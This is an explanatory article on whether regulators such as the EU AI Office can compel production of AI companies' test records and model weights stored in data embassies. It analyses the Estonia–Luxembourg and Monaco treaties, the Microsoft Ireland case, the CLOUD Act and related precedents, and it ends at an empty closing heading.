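# Can AI regulators reach records and models held in data embassies?

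## Data embassies and the ways a regulator obtains a record

A data embassy is a data centre, or a separate room inside one, where one country holds another country's data under a legal promise that the local authorities will stay out. Estonia opened the first, in Luxembourg, for copies of its government registers. Governments and companies in the Gulf have since adopted the idea as a service to sell abroad, and they hope to host artificial intelligence as part of it. Regulators have gained powers to demand documents from AI companies and to test their models. The most important regulator for this question is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

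Suppose a company sells a language model to customers in Europe. It keeps its safety test records in a data centre in the Gulf, alongside the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let whoever has them run it). The state where the data centre stands is legally bound not to enter or search it. The EU's AI Office writes to ask for the test records. The company could reply that they are in protected premises and that the AI Office should take the matter up with somebody else. Whether that answer would hold depends mostly on who received the letter and what they are able to retrieve, and little on the building.

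### What states wanted from a data embassy

The Asian Business Law Institute's *Data Embassies* (2024) uses "host state" for the state where the data centre is located and "guest state" for the state the data comes from. "Data zone" is a looser term for any data centre, or part of one, where the host state has limited its own legal power over the contents. A data embassy is a data zone that serves a foreign state.

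Estonia wanted a data embassy because so much of its government runs online. A wave of cyberattacks in 2007 took down 58 Estonian websites at once, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*, and Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 added the worry of a military attack. Estonia tried a commercial cloud with Microsoft that year but found that it gave too little control, as Talmazan reported in *Why this tiny Baltic nation is building a digital embassy*. It settled on a server room in Luxembourg, at a cost of 200,000 to 300,000 euros a year, and began with four databases, including the land and business registers. Monaco followed in 2021 because it is so small, at about two square kilometres, that any disaster that destroyed its servers would probably destroy a local backup too.

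Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg is not an embassy in law, and the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects embassies and diplomats, does not apply to it, according to the memorandum that Luxembourg's government sent to its parliament with the treaty, in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017). The name has caused some confusion. Estonia's chief information officer told Talmazan, "It's our territory, our jurisdiction," and the Luxembourg government's web page also describes the centres as sovereign territory of the guest. The memorandum deserves more weight than a page written to attract customers. The Singaporean lawyer Yeong Zee Kin explains in *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors* that even a real embassy is not foreign soil, because local law applies inside it and the host state merely refrains from searching the premises or arresting the diplomats.

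So the guest state gets a promise of restraint from one government. Other governments have promised nothing.

### From government backups to commercial hosting

Estonia's servers hold the state's own archives. Yeong calls this the security model and contrasts it with a developmental model, in which the host state hopes to attract investment in data centres. Bahrain followed the developmental model in 2018 with a law that allows foreign law to govern what cloud customers store there. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia opened a consultation on a draft law that provides for several kinds of hub, some open to private customers.

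AI gave data embassies a second purpose, which is access to computing power. Few countries can afford the chips and electricity that large models need. Some are also short of water and power, a problem that Malaysia's digital minister described at a Davos session reported on Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026) page. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) therefore sorts the possible uses into four tiers, from lowest to highest: backup, running essential systems from abroad, keeping public services going through a crisis, and access to computing power that a state could not build at home. Only backup has much of a track record. The definition in the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) is wider still and covers the data and computing of a guest "organization" as well as a guest country.

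G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, advertises an arrangement in which sovereignty works "like a flag that travels with a workload", but governments must first sign agreements with each other. Nighat (2026), in *Data embassies*, calls Bahrain and Saudi Arabia "sovereignty-sellers" and doubts that the product is worth much when American companies supply the chips and the cloud software. She also notes that drone strikes hit Amazon's data centres in the region in March 2026. The strikes made governments keener to store copies abroad but weakened the Gulf's claim to be a safe place for them.

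Data embassies are less developed than their marketing suggests. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) found in January that few governments had adopted the concept, and Saudi Arabia's proposed law was still a draft in May. That law would govern the hosting of data, not AI systems, according to the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. The hardware is further along than the law. Advanced American AI chips reached the Emirates in May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships*, and Amazon planned to open its first Saudi cloud region in December, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). A company could find space in the Gulf for a model and its records, but whether it would also have legal protection there depends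 on the state.

The move to commercial customers also means that data embassies hold companies' records. EU regulators have little reason to demand Estonia's land register, but they may have reason to demand a company's safety tests, because a company is subject to the laws of every place where it sells.

### Three routes to a record

An authority that wants a record can order someone to hand it over, search for it and seize it, or ask the state where it is held for help. The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, has separate provisions for production orders, search and seizure, and mutual assistance between states. The convention deals with criminal investigations, but a regulator has the same three options to the extent that its own law grants them.

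**Ordering the person who controls the record.** A production order is a binding demand that a person hand over records, wherever the records are. Article 18 of the convention, as quoted in the Council of Europe's guidance, requires each member state to enable its authorities to order a person on its territory to submit data in that person's "possession or control". The article sets no condition on where the computer is located. American courts apply a similar test, "possession, custody or control", which covers records that a person holds or has the right or practical ability to obtain. Under that test, a New York company would probably have to produce a Dublin subsidiary's files if its staff can open them from their own desks.

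Inviolability bars the host state's officials from entering, searching or seizing. It does not on its face block an order to produce a record, because an employee can log in, copy the file and send it to the regulator without any official entering the premises. Luxembourg's memorandum states explicitly that the Estonian treaty gives no immunity to natural persons, so even there the employees who hold the passwords have no special status.

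Other laws can still conflict with an order for records. A blocking statute forbids people to give certain information to foreign authorities. France, for example, has one that bars handing over commercial documents as evidence for foreign proceedings except through treaty channels. A company ordered to produce information covered by a blocking statute must break one law or the other. American courts deal with the conflict partly through comity, which means weighing another state's interests before ordering something that state's law forbids. A judge faced with the French statute might ask how badly the case needs the documents and whether there is another way to get them. A host state that wanted its data zone to withstand foreign orders would need a blocking statute aimed at the people who control the data, because physical security would not be enough.

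An order works only if the recipient obeys it. A regulator can fine a company that refuses, or restrict its sales, but only if the company has money or customers within the regulator's reach. This is one reason the EU requires model providers from outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it, whom the AI Office can contact.

**Entering the place.** Under international law, a state may often make rules for conduct abroad that affects it. For example, the EU can require a Californian company to document a model that it sells in Europe. But enforcement jurisdiction, the power to act physically or coercively, normally ends at the border, so the EU cannot send inspectors to California to seize the company's records.

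Inviolability prevents the host state from obtaining records by searching the data embassy. Luxembourg's police may not enter Estonia's server room with a search warrant unless Estonia agrees or an emergency such as a fire requires it. Denza's *Inviolability of the Archives* traces the term in the Vienna Convention to two duties of the host state, which must keep its own authorities from interfering with the archives and protect them against interference by others. Inviolability changes little for an inspector from Brussels, who already had no right to enter a data centre in the Gulf.

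Immunity from legal process is a separate protection that shields a state or its property from court proceedings and enforcement. For instance, a supplier with an unpaid bill could not have a Luxembourg court seize Estonia's servers. Lawyers at the firm Baker Botts, in Bloomberg Law's *Baker Botts partners examine benefits, risks of data embassies*, equate the "embassy" status that governments seek for their data centres with this immunity. Because the immunity belongs to states, a private AI company does not acquire it by renting racks in the same building as a state's servers.

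Remote access falls between ordering someone to produce a record and entering the premises to get it. An investigator who logs in to a foreign server from her own office doesn't physically enter the host state, but that state may still regard the login as a search on its territory. The Budapest Convention allows such access when a person with lawful authority over the data consents, and one country refused to join because of that provision.

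**Asking the host state.** The regulator can ask the government of the country where the record is stored to obtain it under that country's law. According to the Centre for Internet and Society's *International Cooperation in Cybercrime*, members of the Budapest Convention owe each other assistance "to the widest extent possible", but only in criminal matters. An AI regulator checking a company's paperwork is not usually investigating a crime, so it would need another agreement or the host state's goodwill.

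Inviolability weakens this route but does not formally close it. The host state can still pass on the letter or put pressure on the company at its offices elsewhere in the country. It cannot send officers into the zone to collect the files, which is the help a foreign authority would most want. Yeong sees a further difficulty with commercial data embassies. The host state may have stopped applying its own public law inside the zone, while the foreign state whose law the customer chose may not know of the choice, may never have agreed to the role, or may have no practical way to investigate from a distance. The host state could then receive a request for help that it no longer has the power to grant.

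Data-zone agreements can provide for a regulator's requests for records. The World Economic Forum recommends that these agreements define and log every disclosure demand made by the host state or third parties. A regulator would then at least know where to send a request.

### What an AI regulator may want

Some of the things an AI regulator might request can be sent out of a data centre as easily as an email, but one cannot be moved out.

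| What the regulator wants | What it consists of | Can the company copy it out easily? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | An account of how the company built and trained the model, and of its abilities and limits | Yes. The files are small, and staff can write a fresh account from anywhere |
| Test results | Scores, reports and transcripts from safety tests | Yes, though full transcripts can be bulky |
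| Incident logs | Records of failures and misuse, often with what users typed | Technically yes, but they may hold customers' data that the law of the zone protects |
| Source code | The programs that train and run the model | Yes. Companies resist because it is a trade secret |
| Weights | The trained model itself | In hours, at considerable risk |
| Access to the running system | The ability to put questions to the model and study its behaviour | No. The company has to open a connection or let testers in |

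The location of the server is mostly a pretext for withholding documents. Test reports tend to pass through many inboxes before anyone files them, so copies probably exist outside the zone. A regulator can also require the company to answer questions in writing, which creates a new document that was never in the Gulf.

Weights are harder for a regulator to handle than records, because it would need a rack of specialised chips to run the model and would have to guard the file against thieves and foreign intelligence services for as long as it kept it. Size isn't the problem, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit line carries in a little over two hours. Companies have good reason to object to handing over the file, and a cautious regulator might not want it.

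The remaining option is to test the model where it is held. A remote connection is enough to answer most questions about how a model behaves. However, the company decides which model the connection reaches, and a tester in Brussels cannot easily tell whether it is the one customers use.

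## The Microsoft Ireland dispute and the CLOUD Act

American courts spent more than four years considering whether an order to hand over a file amounts to a search of the place where the file is stored. The case concerned a suspected drug trafficker's email, which was held in a Microsoft data centre in Dublin. Ireland had made no promise of inviolability, so the case was easier for US authorities than one involving a data embassy would be, but they still lost on appeal. Congress then changed the law through the CLOUD Act before the Supreme Court could rule.

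### A warrant for emails in Dublin

On 4 December 2013 James Francis, a magistrate judge in New York, issued a warrant for an MSN email account after finding probable cause that someone was using it for drug trafficking. Agents served the warrant on Microsoft at its headquarters near Seattle. Microsoft turned over the account information it kept in the United States, according to *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), a later ruling in the case by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. The emails themselves were only in Dublin, and Microsoft asked Francis to quash the part of the warrant that covered them.

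The emails were in Dublin because Microsoft stored each account near the country that the user gave as home, mainly to make the service faster. It did not check the user's answer. A subsidiary ran the Dublin data centre. Once an account had moved there, Microsoft deleted the emails from its American servers, but staff in some of its American offices could still fetch them with a database program.

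The warrant rested on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which sets out when email and computing companies must give customers' data to American authorities. Congress passed the Act before the World Wide Web existed, and it contains nothing about servers abroad. Francis ruled against Microsoft on 25 April 2014. He reasoned that this kind of warrant works like a subpoena, because the company searches for the data itself and no agent enters its premises. The chief district judge, Loretta Preska, upheld his decision that July. The court then held Microsoft in civil contempt, which both sides had agreed to so that Microsoft could appeal.

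Microsoft won its appeal on 14 July 2016 by a unanimous decision of the three judges (829 F.3d 197). The government asked the full court to rehear the case, but lost on a four-to-four vote in January 2017, according to *United States v. Microsoft* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that backed Microsoft. Three more judges had recused themselves, according to the order in the Second Circuit's *Microsoft Corp. v. United States* (2017).

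The Supreme Court heard argument in February 2018. According to Bekker (2018), Michael Dreeben, for the government, said that investigators could no longer ask a judge for such emails, and that no other court that had written an opinion on the point had followed the appeals court. A bill to settle the matter was already before Congress, but Dreeben urged the justices not to wait for it because no committee had voted on it.

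Within a month, on 23 March, Congress enacted the CLOUD Act (the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) as part of a large spending bill, and the government promptly obtained a new warrant for the same emails. The Justice Department (2018) told the Supreme Court that Microsoft's only objection no longer applied. The Court agreed and declared the case moot on 17 April in *United States v. Microsoft Corporation* (2018). It set aside the appeals court's judgment and told the lower courts to withdraw the contempt finding and the original ruling against Microsoft, so neither side gained a binding precedent.

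### Did the seizure happen in America or in Ireland?

Judge Gerard Lynch (2016) joined his two colleagues in ruling against the government, but his separate opinion is the best statement of the government's case. In it, he called the dispute "a very close case" and explained why.

His main point was that the warrant operated on the company, in the place where the company received it. A search warrant normally lets officers enter a building and take things. The 1986 law instead lets the government "require" a provider to "disclose" communications, and it uses the same words for subpoenas and court orders. On this reading, Congress chose the word "warrant" to set the standard of proof, so that a judge would have to find probable cause before the government could read someone's mail without telling them.

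American courts had long allowed orders of that kind to cover documents held abroad. Lynch cited a 1968 decision that a court can demand documents from foreign countries if it has jurisdiction over the person who controls them. He thought the argument was stronger for electronic files. Someone has to visit a foreign archive to sort through paper and ship it home, so a subpoena for paper arguably operates abroad, but Microsoft's staff could find and deliver the emails from their desks in the United States.

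Lynch was also unpersuaded that the case was about privacy. The government had already met the legal standard for agents to break into Microsoft's headquarters and take a server. Microsoft could bring the emails back to the United States whenever it liked, and its contract with the customer did not prevent this. The customer's protection therefore depended on a company's storage policy, and a criminal could get that protection by lying about where he lived.

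Microsoft relied on the presumption that American statutes apply only at home unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. The government conceded that the warrant provisions did not apply abroad, so the Second Circuit had to decide whether this warrant operated at home or abroad. Following a Supreme Court test, it identified the "focus" of the statute and then where the relevant conduct happens. Judge Susan Carney, writing for the majority, found that the focus was the privacy of the user's messages. She placed the invasion of privacy where the messages are accessed, which in this case was Dublin, where they were stored.

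Carney reasoned that a private party whom the government compels to carry out a search becomes the government's agent, and constitutional limits on searches then apply to what that party does. So when a Microsoft employee retrieves the emails from the Irish server to satisfy the warrant, the government is seizing them in Ireland, even though no American official has gone there. She added that Congress had used the word "warrant", which had carried a territorial meaning for centuries. Congress had also let state courts issue these warrants, and she doubted that it would have given state judges worldwide reach without mentioning conflicts with foreign law.

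In 1983 Carney's court had enforced a subpoena requiring Marc Rich, a Swiss commodities trading company, to give a grand jury business records that it kept overseas. Carney accepted that ruling but distinguished it because Marc Rich was handing over its own records, whereas Microsoft was a caretaker of someone else's letters. The government also cited cases in which banks had to produce foreign account records, but the Supreme Court treats those as the bank's business records, in which depositors have no protected privacy interest. Carney found no decision of her court that used a subpoena to make a mere caretaker fetch another person's private papers from abroad.

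The weakest part of the majority's reasoning is its confidence about where a loss of privacy occurs. Lynch thought it at least as plausible that the invasion happens where the person lives. Carney replied that messages in the cloud still have a physical location, while investigators may not know who or where the user is. That is a good practical reason to focus on the server's location, but it hardly shows that Congress had servers in mind in 1986. The government had the better argument about how the warrant worked, but Microsoft had the better one about what Congress had authorised, which is roughly what Lynch concluded.

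He would have preferred to know who the customer was. If an Irish customer had bought the service in Ireland, he wrote, Ireland and the EU would have "a considerable grievance". If the customer was an American in America who had given a false address, treating the demand as foreign would be "remarkably formalistic". He wanted Congress to write rules that distinguished between such cases, perhaps by nationality or the seriousness of the crime.

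A company that wanted to use a data zone to keep data from a regulator would need Carney's theory of agency. If copying a file out of the zone on a regulator's orders counts as a seizure inside the zone, then a ban on entry might also cover production orders. But her reasoning doesn't extend that far, because it depended on the word "warrant" and on the contents belonging to a customer.

### Ireland's view

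Ireland's government joined the case as the state whose territory was at issue. In its brief to the Supreme Court, Ireland (2017) formally supported neither party but ended by proposing that the justices uphold Microsoft's win. It objected chiefly to the American suggestion that any conflict with Irish law was speculative unless Ireland came to court and asserted it. Ireland argued that a state does not give up its sovereignty by staying out of other countries' lawsuits.

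Ireland preferred that the United States use the mutual assistance treaty the two countries had signed in 2001, and it promised to consider a request "as expeditiously as possible". Even with such a willing host state, the US government wanted a way to obtain data without using the treaty. Francis had called the process cumbersome, and many countries had no such treaty with the United States.

The brief also cited an awkward precedent, *Walsh v National Irish Bank*, in which Irish tax officials had sought details of an account at the bank's branch on the Isle of Man, which is outside Ireland. A lower court refused because it considered this a matter for the Manx courts. Ireland's Supreme Court held that Irish judges could order a company to produce records held abroad, but should do so only when there is no other way to get the information, and only after learning whether the order would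 break the foreign law.

*Walsh* is closer to an AI regulator's position than the drug case, because a tax authority made the request under a power in the tax code. The bank's corporate structure mattered a good deal. Its Isle of Man branch was part of the same legal entity as its branches in Ireland, and the judges observed that the bank had chosen this arrangement and had to accept the consequences. The result might have been different for a separate Manx company. A firm trying to keep records from a regulator would probably gain more from a subsidiary whose files the parent cannot open than from any promise about the building where the records are kept.

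### What the CLOUD Act changed

The CLOUD Act's central provision is section 2713 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. It requires providers of electronic communication or remote computing services to preserve or disclose a customer's communications and records in their "possession, custody, or control", whether these are inside or outside the United States. The provision creates no new kind of order, but it prevents providers from using the data's location as a reason not to comply with their existing duties under the 1986 law.

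Congress did not define "control" in the CLOUD Act. Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, in *Defining the Scope of "Possession, Custody, or Control" for Privacy Issues*, tried to infer its meaning from older cases about evidence in lawsuits. They separate legal control from day-to-day control, and complete control of either kind would probably be enough to satisfy the requirement. Courts also tend to expect more from a party to a case, which has a motive to hide evidence, than from an outsider. A parent company that owns a Gulf subsidiary outright but has no login for its servers would be a borderline case, and a judge would have to look at the details.

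The same authors conclude that the Act mostly confirmed what American courts had been doing since the 1980s. Their main example is the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank whose Miami branch received a subpoena for records in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank cited foreign secrecy laws in its defense and lost. European politicians have treated the Act as a much bigger change, and the French government complained of a threat to its "digital sovereignty". Some of that alarm comes from not knowing how far American orders already reached.

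Congress gave providers one new defence for when obeying an order would break foreign law. Section 2703(h) of the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* gives a provider 14 days to ask a court to quash or modify an order for the contents of communications. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not an American and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". While the court considers the motion, the provider must preserve the data but usually need not hand it over.

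The provider must meet a higher standard at the hearing. The judge may quash the order only after finding that disclosure would in fact break the foreign law, that the customer is foreign, and that the interests of justice favour the provider. The last finding requires a comity analysis, and the statute lists the factors. The judge weighs the investigators' need for the evidence, and whether they could get it in a less damaging way, against the foreign government's interest and the penalties the provider or its staff could face. The judge also considers the customer's and the provider's ties to the United States.

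A foreign government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement with the United States in force and gives providers similar rights to object. These agreements let each side's investigators send orders for data directly to the other side's companies in cases of serious crime, without a treaty request. Britain's took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. Saudi Arabia would need one before a cloud company with servers in Riyadh could use the new motion to object that an order would break Saudi law. Without an agreement, the company could still make the older, judge-made comity argument, which Congress expressly preserved. That argument has no set checklist and, judging by the Bank of Nova Scotia's experience, is not very likely to succeed.

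### How far the Act helps an AI regulator

The EU's AI Office cannot use the CLOUD Act. The Stored Communications Act of 1986, which the CLOUD Act amended, gives its powers to American federal, state and local bodies, and an executive agreement with the EU would help only with serious crimes. An American regulator could obtain more, at least in theory.

A demand for a model's weights from the cloud company that stores them may fall under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The law defines a remote computing service as one that offers computer storage or processing to the public, which describes a commercial cloud well enough. It covers material that the customer sent in electronically and material that the provider's computers made by processing what the customer sent. Weights that an AI company uploads seem to fit the first description, and weights that it trains on rented chips seem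 to fit the second. Congress did not have model weights in mind in 1986, and a court might hesitate to call a trillion numbers a communication, but the wording is broad.

Several things could still take a host outside the law:

- A landlord that supplies only floor space and electricity, while the AI company runs its own machines, is probably not providing a computing service at all.
- The provision on stored contents applies only if the host holds them solely to provide storage or processing, with no right to look at them for other services. A cloud company that also has a licence to develop the model further might fall outside it.
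- A Gulf host with no American business may be beyond the jurisdiction of American courts.

The host may also hold nothing but an encrypted file, in which case a successful order produces gibberish.

The kind of order matters just as much. Prosecutors can get a warrant if they have probable cause, for instance to suspect that someone has stolen the weights, but a civil regulator generally cannot. The statute's text lets an agency demand stored contents with an administrative subpoena, which needs no probable cause, if the customer gets notice. But a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the government needs a warrant to read the contents of emails, and Lynch noted that the Justice Department had apparently used warrants for all email contents since 2013. An AI company would surely argue that its model weights deserve no less protection than email. The regulator would do better to send its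 demand to the AI company.

Cloud companies have tried to reassure foreign customers that they will resist American orders, but they cannot promise to win. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened. Amazon's cloud division said the same year that it had not disclosed to the American government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States since it began counting in 2020. These assurances are consistent with Carniaux's answer because a company can challenge a defective order but must obey a valid one. Saudi Arabia may one day promise an AI company that local police will stay out of the space it rents from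 an American cloud provider in Riyadh, but the provider would still have to obey American courts.

Neither the Microsoft ruling nor the CLOUD Act governs an AI company's own safety tests. Section 2713 covers records about "a customer or subscriber", and a report on how a model behaved in testing is the developer's own business record. American authorities would seek it with an ordinary subpoena, under Marc Rich and related cases, which the Second Circuit did not disturb when it ruled for Microsoft. A developer that cited the Microsoft ruling to withhold its test results would be relying on a judgment that never covered a company's own records and that the Supreme Court has since vacated.

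Incident logs are a harder case because they often contain what users typed. The 1986 law also forbids providers to disclose the contents of customers' communications unless an exception applies, such as the user's consent or a valid American order. It is unclear whether a chatbot company counts as a provider under definitions written for early email and rented mainframes. If it does, the law could work as a blocking statute against EU regulators. A company in San Francisco could tell the AI Office that American law forbids it to send what users typed, regardless of where the server is.

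## The Estonia–Luxembourg agreement and what inviolability protects

The first data embassy is based on a ten-article treaty, the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*. The two prime ministers signed it on 20 June 2017, and Luxembourg's parliament approved it that November by 58 votes to 2. It gives Estonia strong protection against Luxembourg but little against anyone else. It covers only what the Estonian state stores, so it would give a private AI company little protection.

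### What the ten articles protect

Article 3 exempts the "premises", a dedicated space that Luxembourg provides for Estonian data, systems and equipment, from search, requisition, attachment and execution. Requisition means that a government takes property for public use. Attachment means that a court freezes property while a case is under way, and execution means seizing property to satisfy a judgment.

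The same article bans entry without Estonia's approval, but the ban mentions only officials and others exercising public authority "of Luxembourg", not officials of other states or the EU. The omission matters less because the article also makes the premises inviolable in general terms, and Article 4 obliges Luxembourg to protect them against "any intrusion". Still, the two governments were plainly thinking about Luxembourg's own police and courts.

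Under Article 5, the equipment and software licences have "immunity from every form of legal process". It is unclear whether this covers a leased server, because the treaty defines these items as assets that Estonia owns, but Article 5 also treats whatever Estonia installs to run the centre as Estonian property. A state running a large AI model abroad might well rent the chips, so it would want clearer wording on leased equipment.

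Under Article 6, everything that the Republic of Estonia stores in the premises counts as Estonia's archives and is inviolable. Protection depends on who stores the data, not on what they contain or who wrote them, so a start-up in Tallinn isn't protected just because it is Estonian. But if the Estonian government bought a copy of a company's model to run public services and kept the weights in Luxembourg, Article 6 would protect that copy. The developer's own copies would stay unprotected, and a regulator that wanted to examine the model would ask the developer. A company could in theory give the state its only copy of an embarrassing test report, but the government would have to agree to this, and the company's staff would still have to answer questions about the tests.

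The article also protects the centre's communications in the same way as an embassy's. Otherwise, Luxembourg could intercept them without entering the premises. Estonia may encrypt them, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them or breach their confidentiality.

Article 7 forbids any use of the premises that is incompatible with the treaty's purpose, which is to host Estonian data and information systems. Subletting racks to a private AI developer would almost certainly break that rule. The article sets no penalty, and Luxembourg would have trouble detecting a breach because it may not enter the premises. In practice the risk has been small. e-Estonia, the Estonian government's promotional service, lists ten datasets for the centre, all of them state systems such as court files, the population register and pension insurance. The parliamentary committee that examined the treaty expected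 the centre to have no internet connection, according to its report in the Chambre des Députés file. Without one, nobody could sell an online AI service from there.

Either state can end the agreement under Article 10 by giving 24 months' notice, without stating a reason. Even after it ends, Luxembourg may hand the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must guard them as carefully as its own archives until a legal representative appears. The drafters seem to have had an occupation of Estonia in mind, when two rival governments might both ask for the servers. A regulator that persuaded Luxembourg to withdraw would therefore not gain access to the servers, which would go back to Estonia after the two-year notice period.

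### What the reference to EU law changes

Under Article 8, international and EU law govern the agreement, and Luxembourg's own law supplements them where it applies. According to the committee, the clause lets Luxembourg apply its ordinary tax rules, such as the VAT exemption for diplomatic deliveries, without writing them into the treaty.

Estonia and Luxembourg are both EU member states, and EU law takes precedence over treaties that members make with each other. If an EU regulation empowers the Commission to demand a document, the Commission could argue that the regulation overrides Article 3, and neither government could easily disagree after signing Article 8. The argument is sound enough for a production order, but the Commission hardly needs it there, because the agreement does not prevent a company from obeying such an order.

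The argument is much weaker for entry to the premises, because a governing-law clause guides how a court should read the agreement but cannot create a power of inspection that EU legislation has not granted. Even in competition cases, where the Commission can inspect business premises, its inspectors depend on the national police if a company resists them, and Article 3 keeps Luxembourg's police out.

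It isn't obvious who would settle such a conflict. Article 8 sends disputes between the two states to three arbitrators, whose decision is final, but the EU treaties forbid member states from taking disputes about EU law to outside tribunals. The EU's Court of Justice would therefore probably decide whether a Commission demand overrides Estonia's protection. None of this applies to a data zone in the Gulf, where the host state isn't bound by EU law.

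### Why the Vienna Convention was not enough

The two governments said in the preamble that their agreement was "in the spirit of" the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961), but that the convention was "not sufficient" for hosting data. The convention defines a diplomatic mission's premises as buildings, or parts of buildings, used for the mission's purposes. Article 3 lists the main ones: representing the home state, protecting its interests and citizens, negotiating, reporting on local conditions and promoting friendly relations. The list is open-ended, but storing a spare copy of a land register fits poorly with these purposes. Article 24 likewise protects the archives "of the mission", but Estonia's population register belongs to the government in Tallinn, and its embassy does not need it.

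Ian Walden, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, however, argued in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that the convention could clearly be read to support data embassies, though he called its enforceability "somewhat doubtful". Laura Kask, the chief legal officer in the Estonian government's IT office, said that "Estonia didn't want to be the first to go to court" to find out. Estonia's bilateral treaty with Luxembourg removed the doubt, at least in that country.

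Much of that treaty is taken directly from the convention. Article 22 of the convention makes an embassy's premises inviolable and immune from the same four measures, Article 24 makes its archives inviolable, and Article 27 protects its correspondence. But the Estonian treaty gives less protection in two respects. It makes an exception for fires and other emergencies, while Article 22 leaves every decision on entry to the head of the mission. The second difference, which matters more for records, is that the Estonian treaty protects only what Estonia stores in the premises, while Article 24 protects a mission's archives "at any time and wherever they may be". Article 6 of the Estonian treaty does not protect a second copy on an engineer's laptop, even in Luxembourg, unless it is on its way to or from the centre as an official communication.

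### Monaco's stricter version

Monaco signed an agreement with Luxembourg on 15 July 2021. Luxembourg's foreign minister, Asselborn (2022), put it to parliament in *Projet de loi 7957* with much the same explanation as for Estonia's agreement. The text is longer than Estonia's, and several of the changes are relevant to regulators.

| | Estonia (2017) | Monaco (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who may not enter without consent | Those of Luxembourg | Those of Luxembourg or of any foreign body |
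| Remote access to the data | No specific rule | Luxembourg's officials need Monaco's consent |
| Whose data | Data that the Republic of Estonia stores | Data that Monaco stores, with "Monaco" including any entity it designates |
| Equipment | Immune from every form of legal process | Immune from execution |
| Governing law | International and EU law, then Luxembourg's law | General principles of international law, then Luxembourg's law |
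| Notice to end the agreement | 24 months | 12 months |

The rule on remote access names only Luxembourg's officials. If an official in Brussels or Washington logged in from there, only the general statement that the data are inviolable could apply, and that statement binds only Luxembourg. The wider ban on entry also binds only Luxembourg. Monaco could blame Luxembourg for letting an American agent into the room, but it could not invoke the treaty against the United States.

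Under the changed definitions, Monaco can designate an entity, which could be a private firm such as an AI company, and the data that entity stores would then count as Monaco's. The treaty's preamble limits this by giving the aim as protecting data that Monaco holds in exercising its powers as a sovereign state, and Article 9 requires the premises to serve the agreed purpose. A contractor that runs the principality's tax system fits that description, but a developer that wants to keep its safety tests out of sight does not.

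Monaco is not an EU member, which presumably explains why the governing-law clause leaves out EU law. EU regulations still apply, because they are part of the law in force in Luxembourg. If the Commission validly required Luxembourg to do something the agreement forbade, Luxembourg would have to breach either the agreement or EU law. The 2021 treaty with Monaco would not excuse a breach of EU law, which makes allowances only for treaties concluded before a state joined the EU.

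The Monaco agreement also lets representatives of Monaco's own judicial authorities into the room. A foreign prosecutor who wanted something held there could therefore send the request to Monaco instead of Luxembourg, and a Monegasque judge could have it retrieved. Estonia can retrieve its own data too. Requests for material in a true data embassy should go to the guest state, whose government may be willing to help.

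In January 2023 Monaco's government proposed a law that would let its courts try people for hacking the Luxembourg centre. The Conseil National's *Projet de loi portant modification des articles 7 et 8* (2023) describes the centre as outside the principality's territory, which is why the bill extends the courts' jurisdiction.

### State papers in another country

A treaty binds only the states that sign it. If Estonia kept another backup with a contractor in a third country, it would need a general rule of international law that protects a state's papers everywhere. Timor-Leste asked the International Court of Justice to recognise a very similar rule.

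On 3 December 2013 Australian security agents searched the Canberra office of a lawyer who advised Timor-Leste and took documents and data. The two countries were then in arbitration over a treaty on the Timor Sea. Australia's attorney-general had issued the warrants on national security grounds. Timor-Leste argued that the papers belonged to it and that such property of a sovereign state was inviolable. Australia replied that there was no general principle of immunity or inviolability for state papers.

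The International Court of Justice sided largely with Timor-Leste in *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014), an interim order that it issued that March. It ordered Australia, by twelve votes to four, to keep the seized material sealed and not to use it to Timor-Leste's disadvantage. It also ordered Australia, by fifteen votes to one, not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers about the arbitration and related matters.

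The judges' reasoning was narrower than the result. They inferred from the equality of states that a state in an arbitration or negotiation should be able to consult its lawyers without interference from the other side. They found that right "plausible", which is all that an interim order requires. They did not rule on whether state papers in general are inviolable. In September 2014, according to LSJ's *Timor-Leste v Australia*, the court adjourned the main hearing so that the two countries could seek a settlement. The countries settled, and the case ended in 2015 without a judgment on the point.

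So the general rule remains unproven, and a state would be taking a risk by relying on it. Estonia's caution about the Vienna Convention therefore looks sensible. A private company is in a weaker position, because even the narrow right that the judges accepted belongs to a state in a dispute with another state. If the AI Office demanded a developer's test results, the developer could not use the Timor-Leste order to resist.

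### Copies held elsewhere

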